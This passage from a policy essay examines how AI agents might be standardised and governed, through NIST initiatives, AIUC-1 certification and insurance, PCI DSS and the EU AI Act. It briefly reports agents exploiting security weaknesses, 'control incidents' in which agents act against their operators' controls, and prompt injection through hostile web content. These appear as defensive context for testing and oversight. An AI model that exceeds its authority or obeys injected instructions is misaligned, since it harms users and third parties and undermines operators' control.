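The groups disagreed most over how much to require. Banking and software trade groups asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe a technology. TechNet, which represents technology companies, pointed to aviation, where regulators specify the required result and let manufacturers choose the design. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists, wanted NIST to create incentives for companies to build security in from the start.

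TechNet's aviation comparison has a weakness, because a performance rule needs a reliable test, and the Five Eyes agencies warned that existing tests of agents can miss critical problems. For now, some design rules are easier to enforce than the performance rules TechNet prefers.

### Output since the summer

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, draws on the identity comments to describe bad habits that companies are repeating with agents. Companies let agents use employees' passwords, give them keys that never expire and ask people to approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second post in the series. The demonstration project was still being planned in November.

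In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published a more substantial document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security weaknesses, to build ways of stopping agents quickly, and to notify the government of incidents. The practices may also apply to deployers, but the agencies don't say which ones a deployer can leave to the model developer.

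The document does answer one request from the consultation. Anthropic and Microsoft had complained that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit harm caused by an agent with authorized access. The agencies now define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They exclude actions that result from prompt injection, on the grounds that someone did instruct the agent. An assistant that overspends without being told to may therefore have caused a control incident, but not if it was following an instruction hidden in a product listing.

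In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI, and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes CAISI as having $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

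The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Deployers have lost results they could have compared with developers' claims about their own models. Such results are more useful to a small firm than guidance on how to run its own tests.

### How a consensus standard is made

NIST's consultations are open, but they don't amount to consensus. NIST chooses which comments to act on, and submitters can't vote on its decisions or appeal them. Standards bodies work differently. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI.

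National standards bodies vote on whether to take up a proposed ISO/IEC project. A working group of experts writes a draft and has to deal with committee members' comments on successive versions. The national bodies then vote on a near-final text, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A national body that thinks the committee has broken the rules can appeal.

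Consensus here means that no major interest group has sustained opposition on important points, but it doesn't require unanimity. It means little if only vendors take part, so standards bodies try to ensure a balance of interests as well as open participation.

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. This is a rough extrapolation, but a committee that began by debating a fifty-dollar approval threshold would probably finish after the agents it had in mind were no longer in use. It would do better to standardise things that change slowly, such as what a log must contain. The EU has the same timing problem because its AI Act relies on standards of this kind.

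### Protocols that change several times a year

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for how an agent finds and calls outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and four versions, each identified by its date, appeared within 13 months. When an agent connects to a tool, the software selects a version that both sides support, so a tool provider can upgrade without waiting for everyone else.

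When work moves quickly, fewer people examine each version, and those with the most time to contribute have the most influence. Many open agent projects also begin inside one company. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, says Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions to agents, began as Anthropic's work. But outsiders also take part. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, belongs to the foundation's working group on governing agents.

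Protocols that are developed quickly can build on standards that took longer to develop. MCP, for example, handles permissions through OAuth, an older standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Developers who adopt MCP's permission system therefore benefit from years of earlier work on OAuth.

A protocol can specify what a message contains, how a program proves that it has permission and when that permission expires, but not whether the deployer should have asked the user before buying the eggs or who should pay for them. MCP, for example, lets software ask the user for more information partway through a task, and its text warns developers not to use this feature to collect sensitive information. But someone still has to write software that blocks such requests, and the protocol sets no penalty for failing to do so.

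### Recording who acted for whom

Suppose a user lets the shopping assistant spend up to $50 on ingredients. The assistant starts a sub-agent run by a different company, and the sub-agent calls the grocer's ordering system. Twelve cartons of eggs arrive at a neighbour's house. To find out why, an investigator would need roughly the following.

| What to record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
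|---|---|---|
| The user's authority | Up to $50, groceries only, no approval of the final order | Whether the user allowed the purchase |
| The assistant and its deployer | The company, the assistant's identifier and the model version | Who configured the assistant |
| The handover | When the sub-agent started, who runs it, and which limits and address it received | Whether an instruction got lost or changed |
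| What the sub-agent read | The shopping list and the grocer's product page | Whether hostile text influenced the order |
| The call and the reply | Twelve cartons, the neighbour's address, accepted by the grocer | Where the mistake first appeared |

Booth and colleagues cover most of this in their plans to link agents to users, log agents' actions and track the data that agents receive. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions also asked for records that separate what a person intended from what an agent did.

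The grocer's records usually lack most of the information in the table. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* explains that when one agent calls another, which then calls a service, the service often receives only the second agent's credential. It doesn't receive the user's limits unless someone designed the system to pass them on. If the user gave the assistant a password, the grocer's log is even less reliable, because it shows that the user placed the order in person.

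To fix this, the companies need a common identifier that travels with the request, and they need to agree on what fields such as "authorised by" mean. The assistant's deployer may file the job under a task number, the sub-agent's operator under a session number and the grocer under a customer account. Even if each company kept a complete log, an investigator would have no reliable way to match the entries, particularly if the sub-agent placed hundreds of orders that minute.

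NIST points to a design in development called Transaction Tokens. A token is a digital credential that a program presents with its request. In the egg case, the first token could record that the user allows $50 of groceries today. The assistant could pass on a narrower permission, say $10 for eggs, but not a wider one. The grocer's system would check the token and refuse an order for $40 of eggs. The record that helps to assign blame afterwards could therefore also prevent some of the losses.

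This would not catch every mistake. If the assistant passed on the whole $50, an order for twelve cartons might be within the limit and every credential valid. Readers raised this problem in comments on NIST's post. One pointed out that each authorisation can be valid while the agent drifts from what the user intended. The grocer would also learn a lot about the user from a full chain of records. It may be enough for the grocer to hold a reference that the deployer can match to a person if something goes wrong.

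The first NIST project won't cover most of this example. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. This is a sensible place to start because companies can test the existing standards there now. But a grocer or a bank dealing with a stranger's agent needs a shared format more than those companies do, and NIST acknowledges that such businesses may struggle even to tell an agent from a person.

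### Who takes part and who adopts the result

Large companies can afford to send people to standards meetings for years, but most small deployers can't. An engineer who gives one day a week to a standard for three years spends more than half a working year on it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions that those who engage early may shape standards before those standards influence procurement and supervision. This is good advice for clients, but it also means that companies able to take part may shape the standards for those that can't. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

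Wallsten and Oh Lam think capture by one firm is unlikely for now. The submitters include model developers, cloud companies, identity vendors and security firms, whose interests conflict, and no layer of the market is concentrated enough to dictate the result. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that one company could impose its design, but it is less reassuring about interests that vendors share, such as leaving more of the duties to their customers. The filings they list include several from universities and one from California's privacy regulator, but none from a recognisable consumer group or trade union. Written comments take little effort, so NIST could seek them from these groups without asking them to attend three years of meetings.

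A second worry is that making agents work together will get more attention than making them safe. NIST does frame the initiative largely around adoption, but buyers say that poor security puts them off, so a standard that improves security also helps to sell agents. This incentive is weaker when the loss falls on someone other than the buyer, such as the neighbour with the eggs, whose inconvenience doesn't deter anyone from buying a shopping assistant. Safety duties towards third parties therefore probably need support from outside the market.

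Voluntary standards may also go unused. NIST's August post describes companies ignoring identity practices that security specialists have recommended for decades, and there is little reason to expect new advice alone to fare better. Wallsten and Oh Lam reply that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in effect, since government buyers, insurers and courts tend to adopt them as benchmarks. Private certification schemes can have the same effect through contracts. That takes time, however, and building the precaution into tools that developers already want is faster. NIST makes a similar point about consumers, who will keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure way is also easy.

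### Antitrust limits on agreement

Many of the companies that would agree on these standards compete with each other, and US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

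The subscribers allege an agreement on how fast rivals will release better products, whereas a standard for agent identity leaves every company free to release what it likes when it likes. Customers benefit from the standard because the products work together. An open standards process also lets outsiders join the work, object to drafts and appeal.

American law gives some weight to this difference. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against the harm to competition before ruling that the work violates antitrust law. To qualify, the body must have open membership, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process. The Act does not extend this protection to the companies taking part.

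A fair procedure also does not protect companies that abuse it. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal to allow it failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to grant antitrust immunity to the steel company that had led the effort.

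Safety standards that slow down everyone who follows them are the hard cases. Suppose the leading developers agreed, through a standards body, to test each new model on agent tasks before release and to give deployers the results. Releases would take longer, but the delay would have a purpose that a court could examine, and a company that tested faster could release sooner. An agreement to wait six months regardless of the test results would be much closer to what the subscribers allege.

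Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems better suited to agent standards because a broad exemption might protect discussions of prices or release dates. With guidance, regulators could tell developers, for example, whether they may compare how their models fail at payments if they leave those topics out.

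## Two private standards revised by date, AIUC-1 and PCI DSS

The private owner of a standard can revise it without waiting for national bodies to vote. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched a certification standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in July 2025 and updates it every quarter. The large card companies have more slowly revised the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which dates from 2004 and covers businesses that handle card data. Both owners number or date each version, so a contract or an auditor can refer to a fixed text even though the standard keeps changing.

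### What AIUC-1 covers

According to KPMG, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. More than 250 security leaders from large companies belong to its consortium. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is a member, lists JP Morgan, Salesforce, Oracle and Databricks among the companies involved. The consortium therefore includes large buyers of agents as well as sellers, but its members are security executives, and the people an agent might harm have no obvious place in it.

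The July 2026 text has 51 active requirements in six areas. AIUC reproduced it in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach to what its task needs |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection |
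| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop tools from taking unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of important change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that are optional. For the cheesecake assistant, the controls it should have include caps on transactions and limits on how fast the assistant can make them. A rate limit would catch the thousand $40 orders that a $50 approval threshold misses. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

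Some of OpenAI's 2023 practices are also optional in AIUC-1. AIUC describes the requirements to let users pause or stop an agent, to flag risky outputs for human review, and to monitor the agent across all its risk categories as optional. Basic activity logs are among the expected controls, but a full record of what each sub-agent received and did is optional. In principle, a shopping assistant could therefore earn the certificate without a stop button or the records needed to explain a mistaken order.

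### From audit to certificate

An assessment begins with choosing which agents to examine, usually the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps and help the company close them. The Cloud Security Alliance says the whole process takes about four to eight weeks for most organisations.

Auditors accredited by AIUC check the company's controls, while AIUC itself tests the agent and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. The auditor checks which tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and the logs of its calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The test matters because a company can configure a limit correctly in one system but still leave the agent a way around it.

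AIUC repeats its tests at least quarterly, and the company it tests has a full audit every year. Moras, who works at the coding company Cursor, writes that the standard is also updated quarterly, so Cursor has to meet a higher bar at each new evaluation.

A certificate can cover less than a customer assumes. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and that the vendor decides which of its agents to submit. He advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC itself told the FSB that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured the product safely for its own use.

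### Three releases in 2026

The topics of the 2026 releases match the kinds of agent companies were starting to deploy. The January version contained 49 items, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The April figures come from CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, and the July total comes from a count of the text AIUC sent to the FSB.

| Release | Main subject | Changes |
|---|---|---|
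| January | Voice agents | Two requirements merged into others, leaving 49 |
| 15 April | Tool connections and identity | 14 requirements and 23 controls updated or added |
| 15 July | Coding agents | 51 active requirements, two more than in January |

The April release responded to agents' growing use of protocols such as MCP to reach outside tools. CraftedTrust summarises the new emphasis as approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and monitored third parties. The July text includes an optional control to watch for unauthorised changes to a tool's definition after the company has approved the tool. This control suits the Five Eyes agencies' procurement scenario, in which an attacker took over a minor tool.

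The two requirements that raised the total from 49 to 51 are probably those on leaked credentials and on secure patterns in generated code, which are numbered last in their areas. *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), by the app-building company Lovable and AIUC, explains the concern that coding agents produce programs and database structures that act directly on live systems.

AIUC also removed duplication in January by merging a requirement to document system changes into one on accountability, and a requirement for transparency reports into one on transparency policy. It kept the old numbers but marked them as retired, so someone reading an older audit report can still find what the auditor checked.

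Frequent revision creates work for certified companies. The April changes affected 14 requirements, more than a quarter of the standard. A certified company has to work out which changes apply to its agents, alter its controls and collect new evidence, and it may have to do this again three months later. A large company can assign someone to the work, but in a firm of ten people it takes time away from building the product. By contrast, nobody had to be recertified when Singapore's IMDA revised its framework after four months.

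Two AIUC-1 certificates issued six months apart may be based on different requirements. A company audited in June could go almost a year before an auditor checks its paperwork against the July text. Buyers can deal with this by naming a release in the contract and stating when the supplier must move to the next one, rather than asking only for "AIUC-1 certification".

### What happens when a deployer changes the model

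Revising a standard on fixed dates keeps its rules current, but an agent can change the day after its audit. AIUC therefore recommended that the FSB define "material change" and link such changes to reassessment. Its proposed definition covers any change that could reasonably alter the risk of an AI use, the effectiveness of a control, the conclusion of an earlier assessment or the system's "operating envelope". The envelope covers the goals, tools, data, limits and approval rules under which an organisation has agreed to run the system.

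AIUC's list of triggers for reassessment includes changes to the model, its provider or its safety settings, and to prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, memory and monitoring. It also includes a move to new customers or a larger scale. Events outside the company count too, such as a new kind of attack or a newly discovered capability, so an agent may need reassessment even when its deployer has changed nothing.

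If the deployer of the cheesecake assistant replaced its model with a cheaper one from another developer, AIUC would have the deployer map the change to the affected risks, controls, tests, documents and approvals. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a complete one if the deployer can show which parts are unaffected. For the assistant, the exercise might look like this.

| Part of the assessment | Effect of the new model | What the deployer should do |
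|---|---|---|
| Spending cap enforced by the payment software | Probably none | Check that the cap still works |
| Resistance to prompt injection | May be better or worse | Repeat the hostile tests |
| Choice of products, quantities and addresses | May be better or worse | Repeat the tool tests and some whole orders |
| Written instructions | The model may interpret them differently | Test them with the new model |
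| Handling of customers' data | Depends on the new developer's terms | Review the terms and where processing takes place |
| Staff access to settings | None | Keep the existing evidence |

The instructions need testing even if their wording stays the same, because Kouremetis found that models can respond to the same instructions in opposite ways. If the deployer also lets the assistant use sub-agents or spend more, the assistant is operating outside its old limits, and the deployer should reconsider whether to deploy it at all.

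This list was advice to financial regulators. AIUC-1 has a narrower rule. A certified company must decide which changes need formal approval, name an approver for each, and test those changes before deploying them. The changes needing approval are expected to include the choice of model, important changes to the main prompt, and adding or removing safeguards. The rule doesn't itself suspend the certificate when a company changes models, and if the change comes just after a quarterly test, AIUC may not test the new model for almost three months.

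The rule also suggests a catch-all for other changes, giving a 10% shift in performance on evaluations as an example. That threshold is too coarse for payments. If a change lowers the share of test orders the assistant completes from 95% to 86%, its success rate has fallen by slightly less than 10%, but its failures have nearly tripled, from 5% to 14%. An average can also stay level while the assistant gets better at searching and worse at paying. A deployer should set a separate threshold for each action that could cost someone money.

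Deployers know when they swap one model for another, but a developer can update a model without their knowledge. AIUC asked the FSB to encourage providers to give notice of such updates.

### An insurer that writes the rules

AIUC also sells insurance for agents. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, has both the certificate and an insurance policy, and is also a technical contributor to the standard. In principle, insurance gives a voluntary standard some force, because an insurer can refuse to cover an agent that fails its tests, charge more for a risky one or exclude certain losses.

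Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that insurance will discipline deployers faster than any framework document, because no company can deploy an agent that no one will insure. The argument holds only where someone requires insurance. A customer may require it in a contract, but a person who installs an agent at home has no such customer.

Demand from businesses seems likely to grow. In November, as exclusions spread in standard policies, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized companies' AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). A deployer may find that its ordinary business insurance does not cover the assistant's mistakes.

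The obvious objection is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites an argument by another writer, Zack Korman, that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and many ratings were too generous. AIUC's staff also help companies close the gaps that its auditors and testers will later examine.

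AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. That does set AIUC apart from the rating agencies, which did not have to pay when a highly rated bond defaulted. An insurer also sees risks that no single deployer can. If hundreds of its customers build on the same model, one fault could produce hundreds of claims, so the insurer has reason to ask about shared dependencies.

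Whether this outweighs the conflict depends on how much strict tests reduce claims and how many customers they drive away. Suppose each customer brings in $50,000 a year before claims, and the yearly chance of a $1 million claim, the most the policy pays, is 1% with strict tests and 2% with lenient ones. The insurer then makes an average of $40,000 per customer with strict tests and $30,000 with lenient ones. Strict tests are more profitable unless they drive away more than a quarter of the customers, which might well happen if a competitor offers an easier certificate.

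The insurer's incentive to prevent losses also stops at the policy limit. Neely repeats the premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. In the example, the insurer would pay $1 million and has no direct financial reason to prevent the rest of the damage. It may bear even less if it has passed part of the risk to other insurers. Insurance is therefore better suited to enforcing precautions against ordinary, frequent losses than against rare disasters.

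Claims data could partly settle whether certification reduces losses, but no public record yet compares certified agents with similar uncertified ones. If 2% of uncertified agents caused a serious loss each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification. AIUC would have replaced the tested version of the standard several times before the study ended.

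Until such data exist, independent testing would be the most useful safeguard. In October the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC on a joint assurance certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an older type of report on a company's security controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Accountants bring their own professional rules, but their involvement does not change who owns AIUC-1. Letting a buyer choose another qualified firm to run the quarterly tests would be a stronger step.

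To its credit, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and did not ask the regulators to favour its standard. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". That would happen if AIUC-1 became the only certificate anyone asked for and its tests missed a risk.

### How contracts make PCI DSS binding

PCI DSS shows that a private standard can be enforced when its owners control something businesses need. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard. The council writes the rules and qualifies the assessors but does not impose penalties. The card companies require the banks that process card payments to ensure that their merchants comply, and the banks put this requirement in their merchant contracts. A merchant that refuses may face financial penalties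 or lose the ability to take cards.

After a 2010 intrusion at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13 million in charges from the retailer's banks. The banks recovered the money from Genesco, which then sued Visa to get it back. A merchant in this position bears the cost even though it has no contract with Visa and little say in the rules.

The largest merchants have a yearly assessment, while most small ones assess themselves by questionnaire. Many merchants also need a quarterly scan of their internet-facing systems by an approved company. AIUC's schedule of annual audits and quarterly tests is similar.

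### A written record of who does what

Few merchants handle card payments entirely on their own. An online grocer may use one company to host its website and another to run its payment page, and each could assume that the other is checking for malicious code. To prevent this, PCI DSS requires the grocer to keep a record of which requirements each service provider meets, which the grocer meets itself and which they share. The providers must supply this information when the grocer asks, and acknowledge in writing that they are responsible for the card data they handle.

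The record exposes gaps before a loss occurs. If neither company's column includes checking the scripts on the payment page, the grocer can see that nobody is doing it. The record does not make the division fair, since a large provider can still offer its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

The same method would work well for agents. A deployer could record who tests the model for prompt injection, who announces model updates, who enforces the spending cap and who can revoke the agent's access. AIUC-1 has an optional control for documenting how security duties are divided between a platform and its deployers. Making it compulsory would be one of the easiest improvements AIUC could make.

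### New duties with dates attached

The council published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022, after more than 200 organisations sent it about 6,000 comments. The new version added 64 requirements, which the council introduced in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | Version 4.0 appeared; companies could continue to use version 3.2.1 |
| 31 March 2024 | Version 3.2.1 expired, and 13 of the new requirements applied to every assessment to which they were relevant |
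| 31 March 2025 | The other 51 changed from best practice to obligation |

Under ten of the 13 early requirements, companies had to assign and document roles and responsibilities, which needs little new technology. They had another year for most of the changes that required them to buy or rebuild something. At any point, a merchant and its assessor could tell which requirements were binding, even though the text also included some that had not yet taken effect.

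The council can also postpone deadlines. In April 2015, after researchers found serious flaws in an old method of encrypting web traffic, it issued an unscheduled revision that gave companies until June 2016 to stop relying on that method. Later that year it moved the deadline to June 2018 because many businesses could not switch in time. The extension kept merchants in business but left some customers with weak encryption for another two years.

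In January 2025, two months before the final deadline for version 4.0, the council removed two of the new requirements from the questionnaire for small online merchants that outsource all their payment handling. Instead, these merchants had to confirm that their sites were not vulnerable to attacks through scripts. Those that had prepared early had spent money on measures they no longer had to report. If that happens often, companies will wait until the last moment to prepare for new requirements.

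### Certified companies that were breached

Critics of PCI DSS point to companies that passed their assessments and lost card data anyway. An assessor found Heartland Payment Systems compliant in 2008, the same year intruders were stealing about 130 million card numbers from it. Target received its certification in September 2013. Two months later, attackers who had stolen a heating and cooling contractor's login began taking about 40 million card numbers from Target's tills.

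The card companies have answered that the breached firms were not really compliant when they were attacked. Visa said in 2009 that investigators had never found a compromised company compliant at the time of its breach. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers after Heartland was breached.

That defence is weaker than it sounds, because investigators who know that an attack succeeded will look much harder for a failing than an assessor did beforehand, and in a large company they will nearly always find one. Treating every breach as proof of non-compliance also means that no breach can count as evidence against the standard. It makes little difference to a customer deciding whether to trust a certificate whether the rules were inadequate or the assessor missed a violation.

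Still, the defence is partly true. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined in 2019 were still fully compliant when it checked them between annual assessments. Many evidently prepare for the assessment and then let their controls lapse. Quarterly tests should help, and AIUC's agent tests go deeper than a scan for known weaknesses. But they still only sample an agent's behaviour, which is less predictable than a till's.

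### Using the payment-card model for agents

The responsibility record and dated obligations could transfer to agents with few changes. So could the PCI DSS requirement that companies review the scope of their assessment every year and after a significant change. Companies also have fewer duties under PCI DSS when they have less to protect, so a grocer that never receives card numbers has far fewer than one that stores them. An agent standard could similarly set fewer requirements for an assistant with a prepaid card and a short list of approved shops, which would give deployers a commercial reason to practise least privilege.

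The enforcement is much harder to copy. Card companies can require compliance because merchants need to accept cards, and no organisation has similar power over everyone who deploys an agent. Card companies could refuse transactions from agents without a current certificate, but that would only cover agents that buy things, not those that delete files or write code. It would also give the card companies power over a new market, and they might be tempted to put most of the duties on merchants again.

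PCI DSS also protects only payment card data, so an assessor can trace where card numbers go and identify which systems to assess. An agent with access to email, files and a bank account can cause many kinds of harm, and which of them matter depends on the task. A certificate for agents will therefore always need to list the tasks and permissions it covers.

The three-year transition is too long for agents. AIUC's quarterly releases are closer to how fast the technology changes, but companies can't rebuild their logging systems every three months. It would make sense to set the transition period for each change by the work involved. A deployer can block a dangerous tool or lower a spending cap within days, so a requirement to do so could take effect almost at once. New identity systems, or logs that follow a request across several companies, might take a year, with limits on what the agent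 may do until they are in place.

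## Duties by legal role in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies according to their legal roles, and it binds them whether or not they have signed a contract. Card companies, by contrast, can enforce PCI DSS only against businesses that want to take cards. A company that breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

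Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and proposes a shortlist. A warehouse operator with 400 applicants for five jobs buys the agent, uses it for some months and then gives it new tools.

### Providers and deployers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current wording. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

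As in IMDA's framework, "deployer" therefore covers the warehouse operator but not the software firm that built the agent.

| Party in the example | Usual term | Role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Software firm | Deployer | Provider of an AI system |
| Warehouse operator | User | Deployer |
| Job applicant | Third party | Affected person |

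Someone who uses the cheesecake assistant at home has no duties as a deployer. A company can hold two roles. If the warehouse operator had built the recruitment agent itself and used it to hire, it would be both provider and deployer.

### The agent as first sold

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. These include certain safety components of products and systems intended for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

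A provider can claim an exemption if a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that only booked interviews might qualify, though the provider would have to document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict how well someone will work. The recruitment agent does this, so it is high-risk. The shopping assistant isn't on the list, so none of these duties apply to it.

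The software firm has the longest list of duties. It must manage risks throughout the agent's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It must test the agent against metrics and probability thresholds it has defined in advance. The Act sets no figures, so the firm decides, for example, whether overlooking one qualified applicant in fifty is acceptable. It must also monitor the agent after the sale and correct or withdraw it if it does not comply.

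Before selling the agent, the firm must complete a conformity assessment showing that the agent meets the requirements. For recruitment systems, the firm does this assessment itself. AIUC-1 is stricter here because it involves an outside auditor and quarterly tests, but it applies only to companies that volunteer.

To do all this, the firm needs information about the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, model providers must give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and must keep it up to date. OpenAI's 2023 practices contained no clear duty of this kind. Providers can still protect trade secrets, and developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The article lists evaluation results only among the documents that regulators can request. A firm that wants to know how often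 the model misreads foreign diplomas would therefore have to argue that the error rate is one of the model's "limitations".

A software firm that receives too little information from a model's developer can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission published it two days before the rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Act also requires the firm and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information, access and help the firm needs. A small firm may struggle to obtain good terms from a large model developer. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would help.

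If the firm trains the model further on old applications, it could become a model provider too. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this happens only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. Training on a few thousand applications would use a tiny fraction of that.

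The warehouse operator's duties are lighter. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to:

- follow the firm's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

The Act divides the work of human approval between the firm, which must design the agent so that a person can oversee it, and the employer, which must supply that person. Neither duty ensures that the recruiter still reads the rankings carefully after the first hundred.

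Suppose a recruiter notices in the second month that the agent has never shortlisted anyone over fifty. If this gives the warehouse operator reason to believe that normal use of the agent endangers people's rights, the operator must suspend it and inform the firm and the regulator. The firm must then investigate the cause with the operator's help. The rejected applicants are entitled to information about the system, but any claim for compensation depends on other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive.

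### New tools and a new provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or anyone else can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The warehouse operator would become a provider if it sold the agent to other employers under its own brand, although a contract could allocate the duties differently.

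A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its assessed purpose. When the warehouse operator adds tools, the change is substantial only if it meets both conditions.

| New tool | Did the firm plan for it? | Effect | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar for booking interviews | Yes | None on the ranking | The employer remains a deployer |
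| Web search on each applicant | No | The agent uses unchecked personal data and may read hostile text | The employer becomes the provider |
| Email account for rejecting applicants without review | No, the firm expected a recruiter to decide | Human oversight no longer works as designed | The employer becomes the provider |

After adding the web search, the warehouse operator would have to manage the risks, write the documentation and complete a new conformity assessment. The software firm would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the operator. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. Singapore's guidance leaves a deployer to negotiate for such information.

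The test depends on what the firm planned, so the firm has some control over who is responsible. If it assesses the agent with twenty tools, customers can add any of them and the firm remains the provider. If it assesses only two, testing costs less, but customers who extend the agent are more likely to take over the provider's duties, perhaps without realising it.

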